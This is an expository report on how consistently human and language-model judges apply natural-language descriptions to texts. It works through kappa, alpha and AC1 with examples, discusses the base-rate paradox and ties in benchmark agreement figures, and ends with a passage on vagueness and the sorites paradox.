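# How reliably different judges apply the same natural language description to text

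## What it means for a text to satisfy a description

Much research on texts, and much testing of AI systems, depends on a reader deciding whether a text fits a description in ordinary words, such as "mentions risk" or "uses polite language". The reader may be a person or a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Researchers then count the answers and report the count as a measurement. The count is useful only if another reader, given the same text and description, would usually give the same answer. Readers almost always agree on some descriptions, but on others they agree only about as often as they would by chance.

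Suppose a company's annual report says, "We test every AI model for bias before it reaches customers." Two careful readers could disagree about whether this sentence mentions risk. One says it does, because nobody would test for bias unless biased models were a danger. The other says it doesn't, because it describes a procedure without stating that anything might go wrong. Both have read the sentence correctly, but they disagree about whether "mentions" covers what a text implies or only what it states.

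Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, had to settle nearly this question for 7,085 passages from the public documents of 200 large companies. They counted a passage if the company recognised "the existence or relevance" of a risk from AI, and they defined a risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" arising from the development, deployment or use of AI. They excluded stock phrases such as "privacy concerns" with no explicit link to AI, the views of outsiders such as shareholders making proposals, and descriptions of AI products "without mentioning risks". That last exclusion contains the phrase in dispute. The bias-testing sentence would probably pass, since a company that tests for bias treats bias as relevant, but a strict reader could still exclude it.

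Even with these rules, pairs of human reviewers who coded the same sample of passages reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.43 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The main finding, that 32 of the world's 100 largest companies publicly acknowledge no AI risk, is based on such judgments, although a human reviewer checked the evidence for every company and every risk before anything was counted.

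### Predicates as functions

In this report, a predicate is a description that a text can satisfy or fail to satisfy. An item is the text a judge evaluates, or the pair of texts when the question compares two. A judge can be a person or a model. A codebook is a written definition of the predicate with instructions for handling hard cases. When the items are answers to be graded, the codebook is called a rubric.

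In its plain form a predicate $s$ is a function from texts to yes or no:

$$f_s: X \to \{0,1\}$$

Here $X$ is the set of texts, and $f_s(x)=1$ means that text $x$ satisfies $s$. The comparative form takes two texts and returns 1 if the first is "more $s$" than the second:

$$h_s: X \times X \to \{0,1\}$$

So much is only notation. The difficulty lies in saying what fixes the value. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, needed an answer because they were building a system that reads two collections of text and describes in words how they differ. Theirs was

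$$h_s(x_1,x_0) = \mathbf{1}[\text{humans consider } x_1 \text{ more } s \text{ than } x_0]$$

where the bold 1 equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In practice they put the pair to crowdworkers, people paid small sums online for short tasks, and took the majority vote.

Unlike a length in centimetres, the value this definition gives may change with the people judging, even when the texts and the description stay the same. A majority vote also discards the margin. Two votes against one gives the same 1 as three against none, so the finished data don't show which items were close.

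Votes cost money, and the system had to check many candidate descriptions on many pairs. Zhong and colleagues therefore let a model $V$ stand in for the crowd and asked it about each pair twice, the second time with the texts swapped:

$$\hat{h}_s(x_1,x_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(s,x_1,x_0) - V(s,x_0,x_1) + 1\big)$$

If the model answers yes in the first order and no in the second, the result is 1. If it gives the same answer both ways, the result is one half, which the original definition does not allow. This prevents a model that always answers yes from scoring as if it could tell the texts apart.

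They acknowledged that, although everyone agrees on what the number 7 means, "there is no canonical way to interpret a natural language hypothesis". As an example, they cited earlier work by Maarten Sap and others, in which annotators from different social backgrounds disagreed about what "this sentence is offensive" means. This ambiguity hardly matters for "is longer in sentence length" but matters a good deal for "is optimistic about the pandemic", both of which they used as illustrations.

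Two years later, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) dropped the crowd from the definition. In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, a predicate applies to a single text, and a prompted language model supplies the 0 or 1. In their example, the predicate "discusses the U.S. Election" gets a 1 on the text "Is Georgia a swinging state this year?", although the two share no words. They used a small model, flan-t5-xl, for their benchmark tests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the cheapest model they trusted with subtler predicates, for sorting real chatbot queries. The function a predicate stood for therefore depended on the model, which they chose partly for its price.

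The same paper deals with disputed predicates by avoiding them. Its prompt for generating new descriptions tells the model not to propose ones like "is surprising", because these mean different things to different people. The prompt also asks for "uses polite language" rather than "uses more polite language", so that each description can apply to a single text. Avoiding disputed predicates is sensible for a tool that explores data, where other descriptions can be used instead, but an auditor checking texts against a rule that contains the word "harmful" has to apply that word.

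*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes a judgment as $J(x,c)=y$, where judge $J$ takes an item $x$ and a criterion $c$ and returns a verdict $y$. This notation treats two judges as two functions, so whether they return the same $y$ for the same item and criterion has to be tested.

### Where people use such judgments

The oldest use is content analysis in social science, where researchers turn speeches, articles or treaties into data by coding them against a codebook. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, redid the coding for 14 published political science studies, which included judging whether a text concerns gun control or contains negative campaigning.

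Developers of AI systems grade model outputs in much the same way. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a model judge gives each response a yes or no on every element of a rubric, and these answers are recorded as a table of ones and zeros.

Automatic description of differences between sets of text is newer. Zhong and colleagues ran their system on a well-known dataset of "subjective" and "objective" sentences, and it gave the objective class the description "is a plot summary of a film". The dataset's makers had collected the objective sentences from film plot summaries, and several later papers had used the data without noticing this.

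Other judgments check a text against a rule. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests whether chatbot responses break safety rules in 12 hazard categories. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied a sample in which 94% of the items were plainly safe. The judges disagreed mostly on the other 6%, which are the cases a safety check is meant to catch.

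### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent judgments of the same items agree. Validity is how well those judgments capture what they are meant to measure.

A measurement can be reliable without being valid. Suppose a researcher replaces "mentions risk" with "contains the word *risk*". A computer will give the same count every time, and so will careful people. But in a passage from Intel that Saeri and colleagues print as a worked example, the two risk labels follow sentences about biases in training data and about misinformation and phishing. Neither sentence contains the word "risk", which appears only once in the passage, in a remark on human oversight. Saeri and colleagues used 165 keywords, but only to find passages worth reading, and a judge then decided what those passages said.

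Word counts also go wrong by catching too much. Loughran and McDonald (2011) applied the Harvard list, a standard list of negative words, to the annual reports that American companies file with their regulator. The count was perfectly repeatable, but 73.8% of the words counted as negative are not usually negative in finance. They included "tax", "cost" and "liability", as well as "vice", which appeared mostly in "vice-president".

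Nakamura and colleagues describe this as an inherent tension. Mechanical rules are easy to replicate but tend to miss the concept, and relying more on readers' judgment captures it but lets readers disagree. Nakamura and colleagues follow the content-analysis scholar Klaus Krippendorff in holding that texts have no "reader-independent" qualities, so two careful coders can differ without either being wrong. This view may be too strong for a description like "is written in French", but it fits the bias-testing sentence well.

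The opposite failure is to understand a description correctly but apply it inconsistently. In an invented example, 40 of 100 passages clearly mention risk. A tired reader who understands the concept misses 10 of the 40 and wrongly accepts 10 of the other 60, so the total is still 40. A second tired reader makes the same number of each kind of error, independently of the first, and also counts 40. The two would disagree on about 32 of the 100 passages. Both get the share right, but their individual labels are unreliable. In the strict sense of test theory, such a measure cannot be fully valid either, because unreliability limits validity. It may still be enough for someone who needs only the share, although real errors won't necessarily cancel out as they do here.

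Because of that ceiling, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, examine reliability first. If two models produce different measures from the same text, there is little point in asking whether "the" measure is correct. This order is reasonable as long as correctness is checked afterwards, since a judge that answers yes to everything is perfectly consistent even when its answers are wrong.

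Chen and colleagues tested this by editing scientific claims in two ways. Some edits changed only the style and should have left the verdict unchanged. Others made the claim overreach its evidence, for instance by dropping a hedge or widening the population, and should have changed the verdict. Human annotators determined the direction of each meaning-changing edit. Across seven model judges, compared at settings where all were stable, verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the style edits but changed under only 31.9% of the meaning-changing edits. These judges would have passed a test that checked only consistency. The gap between the two results may well be narrower for coarser predicates, because overclaiming is subtle and the edits were deliberately small.

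Agreement between judges can be misleading. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, three model judges agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did. The models were following a pattern that the human annotators didn't share.

### Where the variation comes from

A verdict $y$ depends on the item $x$, the predicate's wording $s$, the judge $J$, the form of the question $q$ and the occasion $t$. It can be written roughly as $y = J(x, s, q, t)$, and changing any of the five can change the verdict.

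Texts differ in how much room they leave for disagreement about whether a description applies. For the predicate "climate security", Nakamura and colleagues list a United Nations speech as a clear case when it asks what climate change is "if not a risk to development, security and peace". They list as contested a speech on behalf of the Maldives that describes environmental damage as "seriously threatening the very survival of our people" but never uses the word "security". The choice of texts can even determine a reliability figure by itself. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* reports a standard coefficient of internal consistency, which reflects how far the rubric elements rise and fall together across responses. The coefficient was 0.5223 for a model judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for reference verdicts with no scoring error, so it described the collection of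 responses and could not show how good the judge was.

Predicates differ at least as much. In the political science replication, the three authors, all doctoral students, coded 100 texts per study without discussing them. Any two of them agreed on 98.7% of texts for negative campaigning and on 53.3% for emotive rhetoric. Each predicate was applied to a different set of texts, so the gap cannot all be attributed to the wording of the descriptions. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that wording does have an effect, because the same model labelled texts differently under prompts meant to be equivalent. It argues that researchers should calibrate a prompt as they would a physical scale.

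The cleanest evidence on how much the judge matters comes from Boustanifar and Mansouri, who gave seven models from seven companies identical instructions for scoring 1,946 earnings calls, in which executives answer analysts' questions. The models used graded scales to rate qualities such as sentiment and political risk. On average, 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between calls on which the models agreed. Another 33.4% came from some models giving higher scores than others overall, and the remaining 32.2% came from individual models scoring particular calls higher or lower than those two factors would predict. The split varied widely by quality. Differences between calls accounted for 74% of the variation in scores for sentiment but only 13% for integrity.

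The form of the question is whether the judge must answer yes or no, rate the text on a scale or choose between two texts. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists response format as one of five sources of variation in model labels and compares this to surveys, where the same people answer forced choices and rating scales differently. Even when everything else stays fixed, a judge may answer differently on another occasion. People tire or change their minds, and language models usually choose their words with some randomness.

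These sources also interact. Messing estimated how much each contributed to uncertainty in the average safety score on the AILuminate sample. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8%, the wording of the prompt alone for less than 0.5%, and the interaction between wording and judge for another 12.4%. A rewording that made one model stricter could leave another unchanged or make it more lenient, so its effect nearly disappeared in the average over judges. The small figure for wording alone is therefore compatible with the finding that wording matters a great deal. Someone who uses a single model gets no such averaging, and the results of testing rewordings on that model may not hold for its replacement.

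## How agreement between judges is calculated

Suppose two judges label the same 100 texts for the predicate "mentions risk". Both say yes to 5 texts and both say no to 85. Each judge also says yes to 5 texts that the other rejects.

| | Second judge says yes | Second judge says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge says yes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First judge says no | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

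The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which the two labels match:

$$A_o = \frac{5+85}{100} = 0.90$$

Percent agreement does not account for chance. If two judges each said yes to 10 of 100 texts at random, they would still agree on about 82, both saying yes to about one and no to about 81. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, add that a score of 0% means very little, because people working independently would hardly ever disagree on every item.

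Most alternatives therefore subtract a baseline $A_e$, the agreement expected by chance, and divide by the room left above it:

$$\frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

The result is 1 if the judges always match and 0 if they match only as often as the baseline. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that nobody observes this baseline separately from the data. It follows from an assumption about how the labels would be distributed by chance, and that assumption differs between coefficients. Hayes and Krippendorff mention a 1988 comparison of 43 coefficients.

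### Three ideas of chance

For Cohen's kappa, chance means that each judge keeps their own rate of saying yes, but the two sets of labels have nothing to do with each other. If the judges say yes to shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the items, then

$$A_e = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

In the example, the agreement expected by chance is $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$, which corresponds to the 82 texts mentioned earlier. Kappa is therefore $(0.90-0.82)/(1-0.82) = 0.44$.

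Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. It is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. To get $D_e$, one puts all the labels in a single pool, forgets who gave them, and draws pairs at random. For two judges and yes-or-no labels, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, reduces this to

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{(n-1)\,o_{01}}{n_0 n_1}$$

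Here $n$ is the number of labels, $n_1$ is the number of yeses, $n_0$ is the number of noes, and $o_{01}$ is the number of texts on which the judges disagree. The example has 200 labels (20 yeses and 180 noes) and 10 texts on which the judges disagree, so alpha is $1 - (199 \times 10)/(180 \times 20) = 0.45$.

Alpha and kappa are nearly equal here because the two judges say yes equally often. If all 10 disputed yeses came from the first judge, the first judge would say yes to 15 texts and the second to 5. Kappa would then rise slightly to 0.46, while alpha would stay at 0.45. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a flaw in kappa, since a consistent difference between judges is itself a form of unreliability. The effect is tiny in this example but can be much larger.

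Alpha also handles more than two judges, missing labels and ordered scales. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five people rated 40 newspaper articles on whether a political challenger came across as a sure loser, somewhat competitive, competitive or a likely winner, giving 159 of the 200 possible ratings. Alpha is 0.48 if every mismatch counts the same, but 0.76 if the calculation accounts for the order of the ratings, because most of the disagreements were only one step apart.

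The third idea of chance comes from Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, which introduced a coefficient called AC1. Gwet supposes that a judge who knows the answer gives it, and a judge who doesn't flips a fair coin. Chance agreement can then happen only on items where at least one judge guessed, and it happens on half of those. Nobody can see which labels were guesses, so Gwet estimates the share of such items as $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average share of yeses. Half of that is the baseline:

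$$A_e = 2p(1-p)$$

When 10% of the answers are yes, the formula treats 36% of the texts as involving a guess and sets the baseline at 0.18. AC1 is $(0.90-0.18)/(1-0.18) = 0.88$, twice the kappa for the same table.

Now suppose the judges label a different 100 texts. Each judge again says yes to 5 texts that the other says no to, but this time they both say yes to 45 texts and both say no to 45.

| | 5 joint yeses, 85 joint noes | 45 joint yeses, 45 joint noes |
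|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Kappa, alpha and AC1 are about the same on the balanced texts because their baselines for chance agreement are all about one half. When yes answers are rare, kappa and alpha fall while AC1 rises.

### Whether a low kappa at a low base rate is a defect

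The base rate is the share of items that satisfy the predicate. When it is extreme, kappa can be low even though agreement is high. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox and have discussed it since at least 1990. Alpha has the same problem, which Nakamura and colleagues encountered in their political science replications. According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), alpha dominates communication research and kappa dominates most other fields, but complaints about both have grown since 2013.

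Gwet considers the low values a defect. In one of his examples, two raters look for a trait in 125 people. They agree that 118 have it and disagree about the other 7, which is 94.4% agreement. Scott's pi, a two-judge coefficient that is almost the same as alpha, is −0.03, while AC1 would be 0.94. The raters never agreed that anyone lacked the trait, so their reliability is less obvious than Gwet thinks.

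Gwet's mathematical argument is better than the example. Suppose each judge is equally accurate on texts that do and don't satisfy the predicate, and the two judges' errors are independent. Percent agreement then depends only on the judges' accuracy, while kappa also depends on the base rate, which is the share of texts that satisfy the predicate. If both judges are right 95% of the time, they agree on 90.5% of texts at any base rate. But Gwet's formula gives a kappa of 0.81 when half the texts satisfy the predicate, 0.47 when one in 18 does, and 0.14 when one in 100 does.

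These judges would produce almost exactly the two tables in the worked example. If one text in 18 truly mentions risk, each judge would say yes to 10 texts in 100, and both would say yes to about 5 and no to about 85. If half the texts mention risk, both would say yes to about 45 and no to about 45. Kappa can therefore fall from 0.80 to 0.44 without either judge becoming less careful, which is a good reason not to read it as a measure of how careful the judges are.

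The low kappa in this example is also a fair warning about the labels, even though the judges are as accurate as before. When one text in 18 mentions risk, only about 5 of the 10 texts that each judge labels yes actually mention it. Most texts don't mention risk, so even a 5% error rate produces many false yeses. A researcher who wanted a list of texts that mention risk would get one that was nearly half wrong.

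Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, defend kappa on similar grounds. They note that if two judges each say yes to 90% of items, they must agree on at least 80%. At that minimum, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. The equivalent case in the worked example would be two judges who each say yes to 10 texts but never to the same one. If their labels were unrelated, AC1 would be 0.78, so the observed 0.88 is only 0.10 above what two people could get without reading the texts.

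They also point out that $2p(1-p)$, which Gwet calls chance agreement, is the rate at which two unrelated judges with the same share of yeses would *disagree*. Gwet can answer that the formula comes from a different model of guessing, but that model requires unsure judges to choose yes or no with equal probability. This seems unlikely for text. Someone who has just read 50 texts that don't mention risk, and is unsure about the next one, will probably lean towards no.

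In the extreme case, one judge gives every item the same label. Kappa is then 0 however often the other judge agrees, or undefined if the other judge also uses only that label. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), where two annotators checked the output of a system that collects reports of AI harms from social media. In some samples, one annotator chose only the common label, and kappa was 0. The paper treats the zeros as an artefact and concludes from percent agreement and AC1 that the annotators were reliable. They may well have been, but a sample in which one annotator never used the other label can't show whether that annotator would have recognised a case of it.

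*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 instead of kappa to compare models that select studies for a literature review. Most candidate studies belong to one category, so even a few errors would bring kappa close to zero. The paper also notes that missing a relevant study is worse than including an irrelevant one, and it reports the share of relevant studies lost separately. This separate figure is needed because AC1 could stay high even if two models disagreed about most of the few relevant studies.

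Menzner and Leidner don't think any coefficient can settle the matter, because how much it matters that two judges agree a label doesn't apply depends on the task. In their example, people may disagree about whether a drawing looks like a rabbit or a duck, but they all agree that it isn't any other animal. Adding more animals to the list raises agreement without making anyone better at the original question. By contrast, when engineers inspect an aircraft against a list of possible defects, most of the defects should be absent, and agreement that a defect is absent is valuable.

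They recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, and reporting agreement on yeses and noes separately. In the worked example, the judges gave 20 yeses between them, and 10 of these matched a yes from the other judge, so positive agreement is 50%. Of their 180 noes, 170 matched, so negative agreement is 94%. These two percentages are more useful here than any of the coefficients, because they show that the judges mostly agree on what doesn't mention risk but agree only half the time on what does. Calculating them also requires no theory of how judges guess.

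### An agreement of 85% beside a kappa of 0.48

Developers often test a model judge by how often it agrees with people. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran this test on 21 models from nine providers in March and April 2026. One of their three benchmarks was MT-Bench, in which a judge sees two chatbot answers to the same question and says which is better or calls a tie. Over 2,391 comparisons, the models agreed with human experts 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues conclude that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48, and that percent agreement greatly overstates how well these judges tell answers apart.

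They explain this by saying that the human labels split evenly between the first answer, the second answer and a tie, which makes the chance baseline about one third. But with that baseline, 85% agreement would give a kappa of $(0.85-0.33)/(1-0.33) = 0.78$. With two balanced labels and no ties, kappa would be 0.70. A kappa of 0.48 would require a baseline of about 0.71, as if the person and the model had both given one particular verdict on more than four fifths of the comparisons. A baseline that high contradicts their description of the benchmark as balanced.

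The two figures more likely cover different items. Norman and colleagues calculate the 85% only on comparisons where the human expert picked a winner. They don't say whether they also left ties out of kappa, but they describe three balanced labels, which implies that they kept the ties in.

Suppose, for example, that people call a tie on one fifth of the comparisons and the model never does. If the model matches them on 85% of the rest, it matches them on only 68% of all comparisons. If both split their other verdicts evenly between the two options, the agreement expected by chance is 0.40 and kappa is 0.47.

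The original MT-Bench results fit this explanation. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of first-turn votes when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. Verdicts that flipped when the answers swapped places also counted as ties. If chance agreement is one third, 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49.

Agreement drops similarly on other benchmarks when ties are included. *SeaExam and SeaBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o agreed with human votes on questions in Southeast Asian languages 91.3% of the time without ties and 64.9% with them. In *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests whether models can rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, an automated judge picked the same winner as people in 72.4% of cases where the person had a preference. When ties counted as a third verdict, agreement fell to 51–53%, and kappa was 0.25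 to 0.28. People often called ties, but the judge rarely gave two figures the same score.

RewardBench, another of the three benchmarks that Norman and colleagues used, allows a check because its human labels contain no ties. With two balanced labels, kappa should be close to twice the agreement rate minus one. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the labels 94.3% of the time, so its kappa should be about 0.89, and the reported value is 0.88. For Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model, the expected kappa is 0.66 and the reported value is 0.62. The average gap between agreement and kappa was about 10 percentage points on RewardBench, compared with 38.6 on MT-Bench.

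Correcting for chance probably explains the drop from 85% to about 0.70, and the ties explain most of the remaining drop to 0.48. The lower kappa is still the relevant figure for anyone who needs a judge to recognise when two answers are equally good. But the 85% and the 0.48 cover different sets of verdicts, so it is misleading to present the second as the first corrected for chance. Norman and colleagues are right to recommend reporting kappa alongside agreement, provided both cover the same items.

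Norman and colleagues also give an unusually clear example of the base-rate problem. The standard code for feeding RewardBench's pairs of answers to a model judge always puts the better answer first. Every human label is then "first", so kappa is 0 for every judge, however good. This zero is useful, because a model that always chose the first answer would score 100% agreement on such data. They randomised the order, as the benchmark's official script does, and got kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

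A judge's kappa on one set of items, even if properly calculated, may not hold on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. Kappas on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, so judges that looked similar on MT-Bench differed widely there.

### Why a high correlation is not agreement

Researchers sometimes report the correlation between two judges' scores instead of their agreement. Correlation measures whether the scores rise and fall together, so a constant difference between them does not affect it.

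Suppose two judges score 100 texts from 0 to 10 for how strongly each text mentions risk, and the second judge always gives two points more than the first. The correlation between their scores is 1. But if a score of 5 or more counts as a yes, the judges disagree on every text that the first judge scored 3 or 4.

| Number of texts | First judge's score | Second judge's score | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
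| 40 | 1 | 3 | no, no |
| 30 | 3 | 5 | no, yes |
| 20 | 4 | 6 | no, yes |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | yes, yes |

The first judge labels 10% of the texts as mentioning risk and the second labels 60%. They agree on half the texts. Kappa is 0.14 and alpha is −0.09, and Hayes and Krippendorff's complaint about kappa matters more here. Kappa is positive because the judges agree more often than they would by chance if each kept their own rate. Alpha counts the difference in rates as disagreement, and it is negative because the judges disagree slightly more often than they would if their labels were pooled and paired at random.

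A perfect correlation between judges may be enough to rank texts by how much they discuss risk. It is not enough if the result is a count, because one judge can still score consistently higher than another. Such differences matter in practice for model judges, since about a third of the variation in Boustanifar and Mansouri's earnings-call scores came from some models scoring higher than others overall.

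### Cut-offs

The usual scale for interpreting kappa comes from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called values up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a guide, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Researchers still use them. For example, *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares two models' labels for research papers, uses this scale to interpret its kappas, though it also reports percent agreement and AC1.

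Content analysts tend to follow a stricter rule associated with Krippendorff. They rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8, and discard data with a lower alpha. The minimum is supposed to be higher when a wrong conclusion would have worse consequences, so 0.8 was not meant to suit every purpose.

The same result can look quite different under the two conventions. Hayes and Krippendorff call the alpha of 0.76 in their newspaper example "modest", but it would be substantial on Landis and Koch's scale. The kappas of 0.43 to 0.72 that Saeri and colleagues reported for AI risk run from moderate to substantial on the same scale. Under Krippendorff's rule, the lowest would disqualify the data and the highest would allow tentative conclusions.

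No point on either scale marks a change in how the labels behave. A fixed cut-off also ignores the base rate, so the two judges with 95% accuracy would pass or fail depending on which texts they read. Applying Landis and Koch's words to AC1 is worse, because the worked example would go from moderate to almost perfect, and even the lowest agreement possible at that base rate would count as substantial. Vach and Gerke advise against this, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

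### How uncertain a coefficient is with 100 items

A coefficient from 100 texts is only an estimate of what the same judges would get on the whole collection. For the table with 5 joint yeses, the standard large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval for kappa of about 0.16 to 0.73, which covers everything from slight to substantial agreement. For the balanced table, the interval is 0.68 to 0.92. A sample calculation published by the R Project, which maintains a statistics program, gives a similar interval of 0.68 to 0.91 for a kappa of 0.80 on 100 items in three categories.

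The interval is wider when yeses are rare because so few texts determine kappa. If one judge switched to no on a single text both had marked yes, kappa would fall from 0.44 to 0.36 in the first table but only from 0.80 to 0.78 in the second. Narrowing the interval to ±0.10 would take about 140 texts like those in the second table, but more than 800 like those in the first.

Many researchers use the bootstrap instead of a formula. They draw thousands of random samples of items from their data, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the coefficient for each sample to see how much it varies. Hayes and Krippendorff use a similar method with pairs of ratings. For their 40 newspaper articles, they get an interval of 0.71 to 0.81, and they estimate a 95% probability that the true alpha is below 0.8 and about a 1% probability that it is below 0.7. The interval may be too narrow, because the 239 pairs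 come from only 40 articles and pairs from the same article are not independent.

These intervals account for random variation in which texts were sampled, but not for the choice of judges. A different pair of judges could have produced a different kappa from the same 100 texts.

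## Vague words and borderline texts

Careful judges can disagree about a text because the description contains a vague word. A vague word has no sharp boundary between what it applies to and what it doesn't, and a text that falls in the unclear area is a borderline case. Some disputes over labels have other causes, although people often call any disputed label vague. A method that settles one kind of dispute may not help with another.

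### Vagueness, ambiguity, silence and taste

The predicate "is formal" is vague, so two judges can notice the same features of a text, mean much the same thing by "formal", and still disagree because one requires more formality than the other. For example, they might disagree about an email that opens with "Dear Dr Ahmed", contains a polite request in full sentences and closes with "Cheers, Tom".

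"Mentions a child" raises a different problem, ambiguity, when judges apply it to the sentence "Her only child retired last year." "Child" can mean a son or daughter of any age, or it can mean a young person. The sentence clearly satisfies the predicate on the first meaning and clearly fails it on the second. The researcher can end the dispute by telling the judges which meaning to use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, which also uses the word "child", nobody can end a dispute about vagueness that way. A speaker can't make "child" literally mean "anyone under 18" just by intending it, because that would be a new rule, which might be convenient but isn't what the word already meant.

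An instruction is underspecified when it omits a rule needed to decide a case. Suppose the predicate is "is under 200 words long" and the text has 190 words plus a 30-word footnote. The limit is precise, but the instruction doesn't specify whether footnotes count. The codebook's writer can settle this with one more line, but only if they anticipate the question.

Judges can also disagree because their tastes differ. Two judges applying "is funny" may agree on what the joke is and what "funny" means, yet only one of them may find it funny. A longer definition won't resolve this disagreement unless it changes the question, for instance to "is meant as a joke".

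The four overlap. In *Vagueness*, Égré (2026) treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the possible meanings are close together, like "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm", whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. "Formal" probably falls in between. One judge may go by grammar and another by how distant the writer sounds, which are different criteria rather than different thresholds for the same criterion.

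Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, distinguished vagueness from ambiguity using only yes-or-no answers. If judges share a criterion and differ only in how much they require, the lenient judge accepts everything the strict one does, and more. But people who think of sports as strenuous will accept hiking before darts, while people who think of sports as having rules and competition will accept darts before hiking. Differences in strictness can't produce that reversal. Verheyen and Storms asked 250 students about eight categories, with 24 candidate members each, and fitted a statistical model to find groups of people who ordered the candidates differently. The data for five of the eight categories required more than one group. The same check would work on labels for texts, although it needs many more judges than the two or three that most projects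 use.

Some disagreements look like the result of vagueness but arise because judges must choose between two words that both clearly apply. Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, point out that a square is a clear case of both a rectangle and a rhombus. Someone who has to pick one of those words may choose either, although both have exact definitions. Judges who must label a customer's message as either a "complaint" or a "question" can disagree for the same reason when the message is plainly both.

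### From a formal letter to a chatty one, a word at a time

The classic argument about vagueness is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for heap. One grain of wheat isn't a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains aren't a heap either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC.

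A version for "formal" starts with a stiff 300-word letter. Somebody replaces one word with a slightly more casual one, "require" with "need" for instance, then replaces another, and continues until the letter is a chatty message. The argument is then:

1. The original letter is formal.
2. If a letter is formal, it is still formal after one word becomes slightly more casual.
3. Therefore the chatty message is formal.

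The first premise is plainly true and the second is hard to deny, yet applying the second 300 times leads from the first to a false conclusion. The argument also works backwards from the chatty message, "proving" that the stiff letter isn't formal.

Words differ from one another more than grains of wheat do. Changing "Dear" to "Yo" might well make a formal letter informal in one step, so the second premise fails for some substitutions. But the paradox needs only one series of substitutions in which every step is small, and most letters would allow such a series.

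Philosophers also describe a "forced march" version, in which a speaker has to classify each member of the series in turn, as a judge would when labeling all 301 versions of the letter in order. Unless the judge is willing to call the chatty message formal, the label has to change at some point from one letter to the next, though the two differ by only one word. Few judges could justify changing the label over that particular word.

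### What a yes or no means for a borderline text

*Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) lists three theories among the most popular responses to the paradox. They imply different things about a judge who must answer yes or no about the email signed "Cheers, Tom".

Epistemicists hold that "formal" has a sharp boundary, but that nobody can find out where it is. A single word in the series makes the difference between formal and not formal. The email is therefore one or the other, and if two judges disagree about it, one is wrong and the other is right by luck, though neither can know which is which. The view keeps ordinary logic intact, but even its supporters admit that it is hard to believe.

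Supervaluationists consider all the exact definitions that fit how people already use a vague word. For "formal", these might include "has no slang at all" and "has no slang outside the sign-off". A statement is true if it is true on every such definition and false if it is false on every one. For a borderline email, "This email is formal" is true on some definitions and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. "This email is either formal or not formal" is still true, because one half or the other is true on each definition. On this view, a judge who has to answer yes or no about a borderline email picks a definition that the word's meaning doesn't dictate.

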